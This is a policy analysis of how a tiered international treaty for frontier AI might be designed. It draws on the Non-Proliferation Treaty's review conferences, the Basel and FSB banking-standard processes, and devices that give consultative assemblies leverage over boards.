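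There were 22 signatories at the launch, whom the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts as leaders from 20 countries. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries were:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
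- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. No Latin American or Caribbean country was on the list.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. France appears to have joined since, but the United States and China apparently have not. The signatories have some influence because they include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and several large markets. But they can't supervise most of the companies whose models would cross a high threshold.

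Britain may offer a way to take the idea further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce international cooperation on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the call.

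## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty show about unequal duties under universal review?

Most designs for governing frontier AI have not been put into practice, but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has combined unequal duties with a review open to every member since 1970. It recognises five states as having nuclear weapons and forbids all its other members to acquire any. Every five years, the members meet to review how the treaty is working. The treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low, but the reviews have done much less to change how the five behave.

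### Two classes of state

Article IX(3) of the treaty, as given in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. It has stayed out, as have Israel and Pakistan. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

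| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | Every other party |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | Must not transfer them to anyone, or help states without them to get them | Must not make or receive them, or seek help in making them |
| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept IAEA inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities |
| Peaceful technology (Article IV) | May use it, and must help others to if able | The same |
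| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith | The same, though they have no nuclear weapons to give up |
| Amendments (Article VIII) | Each has a veto | Only those on the IAEA's board have a veto |

The NPT requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and Japan, to check that they aren't building a bomb. Most AI proposals do the reverse. A tiered design for AI would send inspectors to the United States and China because the frontier developers are there. All five nuclear-weapon states have let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites, but Article III of the NPT does not require them to.

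The duties also differ in precision. A non-nuclear state that joins today must start negotiating an inspection agreement with the IAEA by the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months. Article VI commits the parties to negotiate on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or warhead limit, and nobody checks compliance. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty includes bringing such negotiations to a conclusion, but a government can still argue that the time is not right.

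The treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Some AI proposals, such as Stauffacher's, similarly offer access to technology.

These terms are very hard to change. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. France alone could block a deadline in Article VI even if every other party wanted one.

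### How a review conference works

Article VIII(3) lets the parties hold a conference every five years to check that the treaty's aims and provisions "are being realised". As Hartwell and Spilman (2026) point out in *The False Binary*, it does not specify what the conference should produce, so the parties have had to decide that themselves.

A review conference lasts about four weeks and follows several preparatory meetings in earlier years. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, it opens with three to five days of speeches, often by foreign ministers. Three committees then discuss disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The conference president tries to turn the speeches and discussions into a final document. Since 1995, the usual aim has been to judge the past five years and set out action for the next five.

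The parties adopt the document by consensus, meaning that nobody formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a government can therefore join a consensus while disliking much of the text. If attempts at consensus fail, the rules allow the president to wait 48 hours and then let the conference decide by a two-thirds majority vote, but no review conference has adopted a decision this way.

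There is a good reason for this reluctance, since a disarmament plan is of limited use if the states with the weapons have voted against it. But consensus lets each nuclear-weapon state block any criticism of itself. Other parties can block a text too, so a single non-nuclear state accused of cheating can stop the conference from agreeing on anything. Ebo and Prizeman report growing frustration with consensus across disarmament talks, above all from Mexico, which argues that some states now use it as a veto.

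### What the parties agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010

Only the conferences of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 produced an agreed final document. The 1995 conference did not, but it was probably the most important, because the treaty's first 25 years were ending and a majority of the parties had to decide how long to extend it.

The nuclear-weapon states badly wanted the treaty to become permanent. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* explains that this gave the other parties something to bargain with. In 1995 they agreed to a permanent extension in return for a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The principles included a 1996 deadline for finishing a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and negotiators met it. But the non-nuclear states could make this bargain only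 once, because after the extension they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

At the 2000 review conference, the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including an undertaking by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, considers this the only conference to have reached full consensus on both a review of the past and a plan for the future. Some observers thought at the time that the wording hid deep differences, and they were at least partly right. By the next conference, in 2005, several nuclear-weapon states had disavowed the steps. The US delegation refused to treat them as a baseline, and the conference ended with only a technical report on its own activities.

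The 2010 conference went better. It reaffirmed the 13 steps within a 64-point action plan and endorsed a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone. The president issued the review of the past five years under his own name so that the parties had to agree only on the plan. The Middle East conference did not take place in 2012. The United States blocked the 2015 final document over a new proposal for one, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

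### The 2026 conference

The treaty's eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the first time three conferences in a row had failed to agree on one.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the conference broke down. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a 13-page draft early and cut it to eight pages over four revisions. The last version included a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping that sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-inspected nuclear facilities. Viet concluded there was no consensus and never put the document forward.

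The changes to the disarmament section reveal more about how review treats the states with the heavier responsibility. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft had:

- stressed the urgency of disarmament
- criticised the expansion and modernisation of arsenals
- called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026
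- repeated that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

The final draft weakened or dropped all of these. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, had worked together to remove specific commitments. The five states also removed mild requests for more openness about their own forces, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Sethi and Samudra (2026) traced a paragraph on nuclear sharing, the practice of basing one country's nuclear weapons on an ally's territory, through the revisions. By the third revision the paragraph only acknowledged that such arrangements existed, and by the fourth it had been removed.

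Observers disagree about what went wrong. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that single regional issues sank the last three failed conferences and argues that such issues should not be the focus. Shifting the focus might well help the parties agree on a document. But Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that attributing the failure to Iran hides the draft's own shortcomings. Wan's point matters more for tiered designs, because even if the United States and Iran had settled their dispute, the conference would have asked the nuclear-weapon states for little more than "constructive dialogue".

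The other parties had some influence. The United States tried to delete language supporting the test ban treaty from the draft, but the large majority that favours the treaty kept that language in. The draft would also have scheduled face-to-face discussion of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next conference, making the review a little more like an examination.

On the last day, the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on strengthening the review process by adopting them separately. Russia, China and Iran opposed this. The Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* reported that governments had already failed to agree on how to strengthen the process at a preparatory meeting the year before. The next review conference is in 2031.

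### Did the reviews change what the nuclear-weapon states did?

The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970. The first review conference, in 1975, expressed serious concern about the arms race, but the total kept rising, to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it had fallen to 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

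The reviews probably caused little of this enormous reduction. Most of it came after the Cold War ended, when Washington and Moscow had less use for so many weapons and negotiated limits with each other.

The total also includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Without these, 9,745 remain available for use. That is 473 more than in 2017, and the number has risen for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). By SIPRI's country estimates, the five nuclear-weapon states have 9,235 of these warheads, or about 95%. China's arsenal is growing fastest and has reached about 620 warheads.

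The 13 steps have fared badly too:

| What the parties agreed in 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bring the test ban treaty into force soon | It is still not in force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, if possible within five years | There is no such treaty |
| Carry out the START II arms treaty and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect |
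| Be more open about nuclear forces | Britain stopped publishing the size of its stockpile in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same |
| Give nuclear weapons a smaller role in security policy | SIPRI finds that states are relying on them more |

Nuclear testing is the best evidence that a review can matter. Between 1996 and the 2026 conference, none of the five nuclear-weapon states openly carried out a nuclear explosion, though the United States has accused Russia and China of secret tests and threatened to resume its own. The deadline set in 1995 helped get the test ban treaty written. However, the United States and Russia had already stopped testing by then, so the parties were asking for something the two largest nuclear powers were already doing.

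Hartwell and Spilman cite scholars who see little correlation between what states agree at the conferences and what happens afterwards. This seems broadly right. Agreed documents have given other governments a standard to quote, and those governments still use the 13 steps to measure progress, but a standard has limited force when the states it applies to can disown it five years later.

### The case for the treaty

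The treaty's defenders reply that its main purpose was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that this has gone much better than people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined as non-nuclear states and sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

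It is hard to know how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty, because some were put off by the cost, relied on American protection or gave in to American pressure. But the treaty very likely made restraint easier. A government that worries about its neighbour's nuclear programme has less reason to start its own if inspectors can show that the neighbour's is peaceful. This benefit does not depend on the five nuclear-weapon states disarming, which helps explain why nearly every non-nuclear state has stayed in the treaty through so many disappointing reviews. Inspection has had serious failures, though. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while a party to the treaty, and North Korea left and built a bomb.

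So the treaty's success came mostly from the duties on the states without weapons. Unlike Article VI, these duties are precise and somebody checks them, and the most powerful states want them enforced. If precision explains the success, a well-drafted AI safety duty might bind the United States and China. But if the success depended on powerful states wanting enforcement, the two countries might ignore even a well-drafted duty once it became inconvenient.

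The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow suggest that precision helps. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed on-site inspections. Both sides met the limits by the 2018 deadline, though inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. But each side accepted the limits because the other did, each could inspect the other, and neither had agreed to answer to an assembly of all states.

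### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

Many non-nuclear states eventually stopped waiting for the reviews to produce disarmament. The 2010 review conference had expressed concern about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and governments and campaigners used this language to build support for a ban. After the 2015 conference failed, they took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations without the consent of the nuclear-weapon states.

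In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its parties from having, using or threatening to use them. The nuclear-armed states could not block the vote and stayed away from the talks. The treaty took effect in 2021 and now has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons.

The new treaty therefore mostly repeats a promise that its members had already made under the NPT, and it has not removed any warheads. It does include a duty to help people harmed by nuclear weapons. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, its members agreed to set up an international mechanism to assist victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

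They also adopted by consensus a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. Agreeing on this was much easier without the states that rely on deterrence, but their absence also means the new treaty has little direct hold over them. Countries that felt ignored in an AI assembly could respond in the same way, by writing strict rules that no capability holder accepts.

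### What carries over to AI

Article VI shows the danger of vague duties. If an AI treaty required capability holders only to "cooperate on safety" or "work towards" common standards, every state could review their progress for decades without being able to show a violation. A duty to test each model above a capability threshold and report serious incidents within a week would be much easier to review.

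Copying the consensus rule for the review itself would be a mistake. Capability holders may reasonably insist on consenting to new duties, but they do not need a veto over a report on whether they have met their existing ones.

The 1995 bargain also suggests that states without the technology have the most influence when the states that have it need something from them. An AI treaty that expired unless a majority renewed it would regularly give them that influence, provided the holders wanted the treaty to continue.

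A tiered AI design should not copy the fixed date in Article IX(3). The date makes some sense in the NPT because the upper class has a privilege, and leaving that class open would reward any state that built a bomb. In a tiered AI design, the upper class has extra duties, so a cut-off date would have the same fault as Kyoto's fixed list.

The non-nuclear states also had leverage that most states lack on AI. The nuclear-weapon states wanted them to give up the option of building a bomb, and those that agreed can still leave the treaty with three months' notice. Most countries could not build a frontier model soon even if they tried, so a promise not to build one would be worth little. Some states have other leverage, such as the Netherlands' chip-making machines and India's large market, but Malawi would have much less leverage in an AI negotiation than it had in the NPT.

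Most AI proposals, however, would place lighter duties on the states that hold the technology. Article VI commits governments to negotiate away weapons they believe keep them safe. A duty to test models and report accidents would let development continue, and it would fall mainly on companies, which governments are used to regulating. The NPT's record is therefore more discouraging for proposals to halt frontier development, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, than for proposals to make it safer. Even a testing duty could become hard to accept if governments came to see their most capable models as military assets.

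Verification may also be harder for AI. Making a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure, whereas anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them. Large clusters of chips are easier to find, but locating them does not show whether a model is safe.

Finally, AI changes too quickly for the NPT's five-year review cycle. The 2022 NPT conference ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the next one, in 2026, AI agents were doing software work that takes skilled people a day or more. An AI assembly on the same timetable would spend much of its time reviewing models that developers had already replaced.

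## What happens when financial standard-setters consult non-members?

The bodies that set international banking standards meet several times a year and can revise a standard without amending a treaty, so they avoid much of the NPT's slowness. Most countries can comment on these standards but have no part in the decision, and no country has a legal duty to follow them. Even so, regulators in most non-member countries have adopted at least some of them. This record gives some reason to doubt that states with no duties in a tiered system have less need of a vote.

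### Who decides

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the main international standards for how banks protect themselves against losses. Its 45 members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance*. The jurisdictions include the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, but South Africa is the only African country. Russia is still listed, although the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, has suspended its access to meetings.

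When admitting members, the Basel Committee must consider under its *Charter* how important their banking sectors are to international financial stability. This is close to the capability-holder principle, since it favours countries whose banks could cause a global crisis. The Committee decides by consensus, and its decisions "do not have legal force". Members instead promise to write the standards into their own law by an agreed date and to have their implementation reviewed.

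The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis, to coordinate policy across the whole financial system. Its only decision-making body is the Plenary, which has 59 representatives of 25 jurisdictions and 14 from international institutions and standard-setting bodies, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. Despite its name, most countries have no seat on the Plenary.

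The Plenary also decides by consensus, and its decisions are not binding. Under the articles that the FSB (2013) adopted, members can recuse themselves from work that conflicts with their own laws or policies. But they must undergo peer review, which the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes as an obligation of membership.

Consensus decision-making gives a powerful member a lot of influence. In July 2025 the FSB shelved new policy work on climate risk after the United States pushed back, as Regulation Asia's *Financial Stability Board* reported. Non-members have no comparable way to stop a project.

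### How non-members take part

Since 2011 the FSB has had six regional consultative groups, each with one co-chair from a member and one from a non-member. The FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* lists 69 jurisdictions outside the FSB, plus two central banks that serve 14 countries in West and Central Africa. Coverage is uneven, since Bermuda and the Cayman Islands have places but Ethiopia and Bangladesh, with more than 100 million people each, do not.

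The groups discuss risks in their region and the FSB's plans, but their job also includes promoting the FSB's policies there. In 2024 the group for the Middle East and North Africa heard an update on the work programme and gave its views on the proposed priorities for 2025 (FSB, 2024). Its next meeting, in Sharm El Sheikh, included another update for non-members (SAMA, *FSB RCG MENA Group Held its Meeting in Sharm Elsheikh*, 2025). These meetings sound more like briefings than negotiations, though the members did at least comment on the priorities while they were still proposals.

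In August 2026 the FSB (2026) appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi Central Bank, as Regional Engagement Chair for two years, to advise on making better use of the groups. It said it can make meaningful progress on subjects such as stablecoins and cross-border payments only if it understands what is happening outside its membership. Non-members have some influence because the FSB needs their information. But Al-Sayari comes from a member country, so non-members still depend on a member to speak for them in the Plenary.

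The Basel Committee has more channels:

| Channel | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Consultative Group | Supervisors from 31 non-member countries discuss new initiatives early on, alongside some members, regional groups, the IMF and the World Bank | The Committee decides without them |
| Observer places in working groups | Non-members contribute while experts are developing a policy | Observers have no part in the Committee's consensus |
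| Public comment | Anyone can respond in writing to a draft standard, normally within 90 days | The Committee generally publishes the responses, but its charter does not require it to answer them |
| Conferences and regional meetings | Supervisors from around the world share concerns and learn about the standards | Much of the information flows from the Committee to everyone else |

Public comment is the most dependable of these channels because it is compulsory for new standards. But it is also open to the banks themselves, and a large bank can pay specialists to write a detailed response, while a small central bank may have nobody to spare. The observer places are probably more valuable, since a text is easier to change while experts are still drafting it.

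### Extra capital for the most important banks

The closest financial equivalent to a capability threshold is the rule for global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. These banks must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Stauffacher's proposal for frontier AI borrows from this kind of regulation.

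The Committee scores the world's largest banks in five categories: size, interconnectedness with other financial firms, cross-border activity, complexity, and substitutability, which is about how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services. In each category, a bank's score is roughly its share of the total for all the banks in the sample. The overall score is the average:

**score = (size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity + cross-border activity) ÷ 5**

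Suppose a bank has 4% of the total for size, 3% for interconnectedness, 2% for cross-border activity, 2% for complexity and 1% for substitutability. Its score is the average, 2.4%. A bank must hold extra capital once its score reaches 1.3%, and the requirement rises in steps from 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A score of 2.4% falls in the second step, which requires an extra 1.5%, so a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another $15 billion of capital.

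The FSB publishes a new list every year. In November 2025 it moved ICBC of China and Bank of America to higher steps and Deutsche Bank to a lower one, according to Regulation Asia. A bank's duties therefore change with its activities, without governments having to negotiate an amendment. Every bank on the list is based in a Committee member, so the members mostly impose these duties on their own companies.

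Copying the formula for AI would be risky, however, because the score is relative. If every large bank doubled its activities in all five categories, no score would change. A similar formula based on shares of training compute would always identify the leading developers as the technology improved, unlike a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations. But developers tend to advance together, so all their models could become much more dangerous without any developer's score rising. An AI treaty would also need an absolute test of dangerous abilities.

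The score also measures a bank's importance to the world, not to any particular country. A subsidiary that hardly matters to its parent in New York may be the largest bank in a small country. That country might want safeguards that the global score does not trigger, as might a government that depended on one foreign AI model to run its public services. This is a good reason to consult countries that have no bank or developer above the threshold.

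### How many non-members adopted the Basel standards?

The Committee has issued three main sets of standards. Basel I, from 1988, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Basel II, from 2004, let some banks use their own models to estimate risk and added rules on supervision and disclosure. After the financial crisis, Basel III required banks to hold more and better capital, and enough cash-like assets to survive a sudden loss of funding.

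Basel I, II and III were designed mainly for banks that operate internationally, but Basel I spread far beyond the Basel Committee's members and had reportedly reached 120 countries by 2005. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) provides the best evidence on the later standards. It divides Basel II and III into 18 components and uses surveys by the Financial Stability Institute, a training body linked to the Committee, to record which components 100 non-member jurisdictions had adopted by 2015.

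| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 10 | 8 |
| Jurisdictions that had adopted at least one | 71 | 41 |
| Jurisdictions that had begun the process | 19 | 40 |
| Average number of components adopted | 3.5 | 1.3 |

The last row shows that most non-members followed only some of the rules, although the first rows suggest broader compliance. Fifteen jurisdictions had adopted at least eight of Basel II's ten components, but 29 had adopted none. Regulators preferred the simpler parts. Of the 71 adopters, 59 had adopted rules on credit risk (the danger that borrowers will not repay), but only 19 let banks use their own models for any type of risk.

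Adoption also varied widely by region. All 12 jurisdictions surveyed in the Middle East and North Africa had adopted some of Basel II, compared with 13 of 28 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

These figures may overstate adoption, because the surveys were voluntary and regulators using the standards had more reason to reply. Spot checks of national rules suggested that the answers were mostly accurate, but Jones and Zeitz draw no conclusions about whether banks obeyed those rules. The data are also more than ten years old. Basel III was still new in 2015, so its adoption has probably grown since.

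### Why they adopted them

In regressions across countries, Jones and Zeitz found that the number of standards a country adopted was most strongly linked to the depth of its financial sector. They also found some evidence that countries adopted more of the standards when their banks were more international, their regulators were more capable and their governments favoured markets. They present the regressions only as a first test because the sample was small. A three-year Oxford project, summarised in *Mind the Gap* (2018), added case studies of 11 countries on three continents.

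According to the Global Solutions Initiative, governments adopted the standards partly to reassure investors and the rating agencies that advise them. It found that regulators did so even when the standards suited local conditions badly. Making Finance Work for Africa's *Basel standards and developing countries* describes how politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya promoted the standards as part of a plan to turn their countries into financial centres.

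Foreign supervisors added to this pressure. A bank that wants to open branches abroad must satisfy regulators there, who will ask how well its home country supervises it. The bank may then urge its own government to adopt Basel II or III, so a standard can spread without direct demands from abroad. *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) also traces the spread of Basel standards to economic and regulatory ties of this kind between countries.

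The IMF and the World Bank, which assess countries' financial systems, strongly encouraged non-members to adopt international standards. They focused on Basel I and the Core Principles, a set of basic guidelines for bank supervision, so their encouragement probably explains less of the spread of Basel II and III. Still, the Global Solutions Initiative lists good relations with the IMF among regulators' motives. One of the FSB's committees is also responsible for encouraging countries worldwide to follow standards, though this is gentler than the Financial Action Task Force's practice of publicly listing countries with weak controls on money laundering.

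Not all of the motives involved pressure. Writing banking rules from scratch is difficult and expensive, and a regulator who follows international practice is less likely to be blamed if a bank fails. However, Juvaria Jafri calls the enthusiasm "often real but sometimes staged" in a review, quoted by Schweitzer Online, of Emily Jones's book on the 11 countries.

### Did consultation change the standards?

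There is little evidence that consulting non-members changed the Basel standards. The best candidate for such a change is an option in Basel II for calculating credit risk that closely resembles Basel I and was meant for developing countries. The Basel Committee clearly had non-members in mind when it included this option, but Jones and Zeitz do not attribute it to consultation.

Much of the rest fitted those countries poorly. Basel II gave a large role to credit rating agencies, which many of them lacked, and its more advanced parts needed highly skilled supervisors. Jones and Zeitz conclude that developing countries would have to modify Basel II and III substantially before applying them in full. The amount of adaptation left to non-members suggests that they had little influence over the drafting.

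Even a seat on the Basel Committee may not give a country much influence. The Committee expanded in 2009, and Basel III was the first of its standards that developing countries from the G20 helped negotiate. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* describes these countries' influence as unclear.

Non-members had more success adapting the rules at home. Kenya adopted Basel II's standard approach to measuring risk but rejected the version that relies on banks' own models. It also wrote liquidity rules that were simpler than Basel III's and arguably suited its banks better. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) found that responses among regulators in developing countries ranged from adopting the main parts of each new standard as it appeared to slowly adopting a few parts. Hardly any accepted the whole package.

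This freedom existed because the standards were not binding. A vote on a binding treaty could have left Kenya worse off, because it might have lost and then had to apply the rules in full.

### Do members follow the rules themselves?

Even members with a vote do not always comply. In 2025 South Africa, then G20 president, asked the FSB to review how it monitors members' reforms. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, led the review, and his interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), found a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation". Members had not fully implemented Basel III, even though they had agreed to it by consensus and its timetable had stretched to nearly two decades.

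The interim report deferred discussion of the reasons. According to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, a second report in 2026 looks at how the FSB's policy development process could improve implementation. The review is about members, so it was unlikely to decide whether non-members should have a greater say.

The FSB does sometimes examine non-members, though. According to CoinGeek, it reported significant gaps after reviewing how 37 jurisdictions were applying its 2023 framework for crypto-assets. Some of those jurisdictions were non-members that had no vote on the framework.

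The members' delays show the risk of relying on consensus and peer review alone to govern AI. The United States and China could agree to a testing standard and then take many years to apply it.

### Does a state without duties need a vote?

The Basel record weakens the case for giving states without frontier developers only an advisory assembly. That case rests on the all-subjected principle and on the fact that a tiered design does not bind these states. No country outside the Committee had promised to apply Basel II, but investors, foreign supervisors and their own banks gave many of them strong reasons to do so. A country can therefore have to follow a rule in practice that it neither agreed to nor helped make.

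But the evidence doesn't show that all these countries were subject to the rules in the sense that gives them a right to an equal vote. Twenty-nine of the 100 jurisdictions had adopted none of Basel II, and the others mostly chose the parts they wanted. They probably had too much freedom to count as coerced in Abizadeh's sense. Fraser's broader version of the all-subjected principle gives non-members a better claim, because the standards set the terms on which their banks deal with the rest of the world. A country's claim is also stronger the more it would lose by refusing the standards. A country whose banks would lose access to foreign markets has a stronger claim than one that would pay slightly more to borrow.

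Almost every country has banks, but very few have frontier AI developers. A duty to test the most capable models before release could not spread to Malawi, which would have no such models to test. Rules on incident reports, customer checks at data centres or safeguards for smaller models could spread to such countries. A Kenyan company that adapts an open-weight model might then have to follow procedures written for OpenAI.

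Basel III has one rule for globally important banks and another for banks that are important only within a single country. Regulators can apply the second rule even where no global bank has its headquarters. Similarly, the FSB set out 12 sound practices in 2026 for financial institutions that adopt AI, and regulators outside the FSB may well apply them to their own banks.

Conditional access to chips would worsen the problem, because countries would have much less choice than most non-members had over Basel II. An advisory assembly might be enough for duties that apply only to American and Chinese developers, but not for rules that the capability holders intend to make a condition of trade.

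## How can an assembly that is only consulted gain real influence over a board?

An assembly gains influence over a board when the board loses something by ignoring it. Depending on the treaty, ignoring the assembly might delay the board's decision by a few months or block it altogether.

Suppose an AI treaty has 193 members, ten of which are capability holders. The board proposes to loosen a duty, perhaps by letting developers release an updated model without repeating every safety test. Nine capability holders and 70 other states support the change. The other 114 members, including the tenth capability holder, oppose it. If the board only has to consult the assembly, the change passes even though 59% of members oppose it. The table shows what would happen under eight stronger arrangements, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

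| Device | How it works | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | The board must answer objections in writing | Passes, with an explanation |
| Agenda right | Members can force a debate | Passes, with a debate |
| Budget and elections | The assembly approves spending and elects board members | Passes, but its supporters might lose their seats later |
| Complaint panel | Independent experts check whether others have followed the rules | Passes, unless the change itself breaks the treaty |
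| Send-back | A majority (97 of 193) can return a decision to the board | Delayed, because 114 vote to return it |
| Expiry | A measure ends unless a majority renews it | Passes, but ends at the first renewal because only 79 support it |
| Separate majorities | A decision needs a majority of capability holders (6 of 10) and of other states (92 of 183) | Fails, because only 70 of the other states support it |
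| Override | Two-thirds of the assembly (129 of 193) can replace the board's decision with its own | Passes, because the opponents are 15 votes short |

An override is the strongest device because an assembly could use it to impose a duty the board had refused to adopt, whereas separate majorities only let each group block the other. An override fails here, though, because it needs so many votes.

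### Reasons and agendas

A duty to give reasons works best when someone can enforce it. American federal agencies must invite comments on most draft regulations and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored them. International bodies rarely accept such a strict duty. The Basel Committee, for example, does not have to answer comments on its banking standards. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund through which mostly richer countries pay for environmental projects in developing ones, must give member governments at least a week to comment on policy papers. A week is very little time for a ministry with one official on the subject, and the rules of procedure reprinted in GEF (2024) only encourage the secretariat to consider the comments.

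Agenda rights let members raise a subject the board would prefer to avoid. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, has an Assembly of all 172 members and a 36-member Council that acts as its board. In July 2026 Vanuatu got the Assembly to discuss whether scientists know enough about the deep sea for governments to decide on mining, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Members did not reach consensus, but Vanuatu will continue working on the question before the next session.

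The right to propose an item gives a member much less influence if others can keep that item off the agenda. Mongabay's *Deep-sea mining meetings conclude after stalemate on key agenda items* (2023) reports that talks at the Authority broke down that year and that delegates reached only a partial compromise in the final hours.

### The UN debate after every veto

The UN General Assembly gave itself a stronger agenda right in April 2022. Whenever a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto, the General Assembly must debate the matter within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The state that cast the veto goes to the top of the speakers' list but does not have to attend, and the debate cannot overturn the veto.

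By the end of August 2026, permanent members had cast 20 vetoes under this arrangement, according to United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024). The Assembly held special debates on 14 of them and dealt with the other six in emergency sessions. None of the 14 debates produced a resolution. Since 2025, the Assembly's president has had to write a summary of each debate with nonbinding recommendations for action.

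Supporters value the debates for other reasons. Arrocha Olabuenaga, in *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262*, called the first one, on China and Russia's veto of a resolution about North Korea, "a great step forward for accountability". In a 2024 speech to the Assembly, Italy said the debates had made the Security Council more transparent, according to the United Nations record. It also complained that permanent members had cast nine vetoes in a year, three times as many as the year before.

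The number of vetoes has since fallen from seven in 2024 to three in 2025 and one in the first eight months of 2026, according to United Nations University. Fear of a debate may have contributed a little, but the earlier rise suggests that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine mattered much more.

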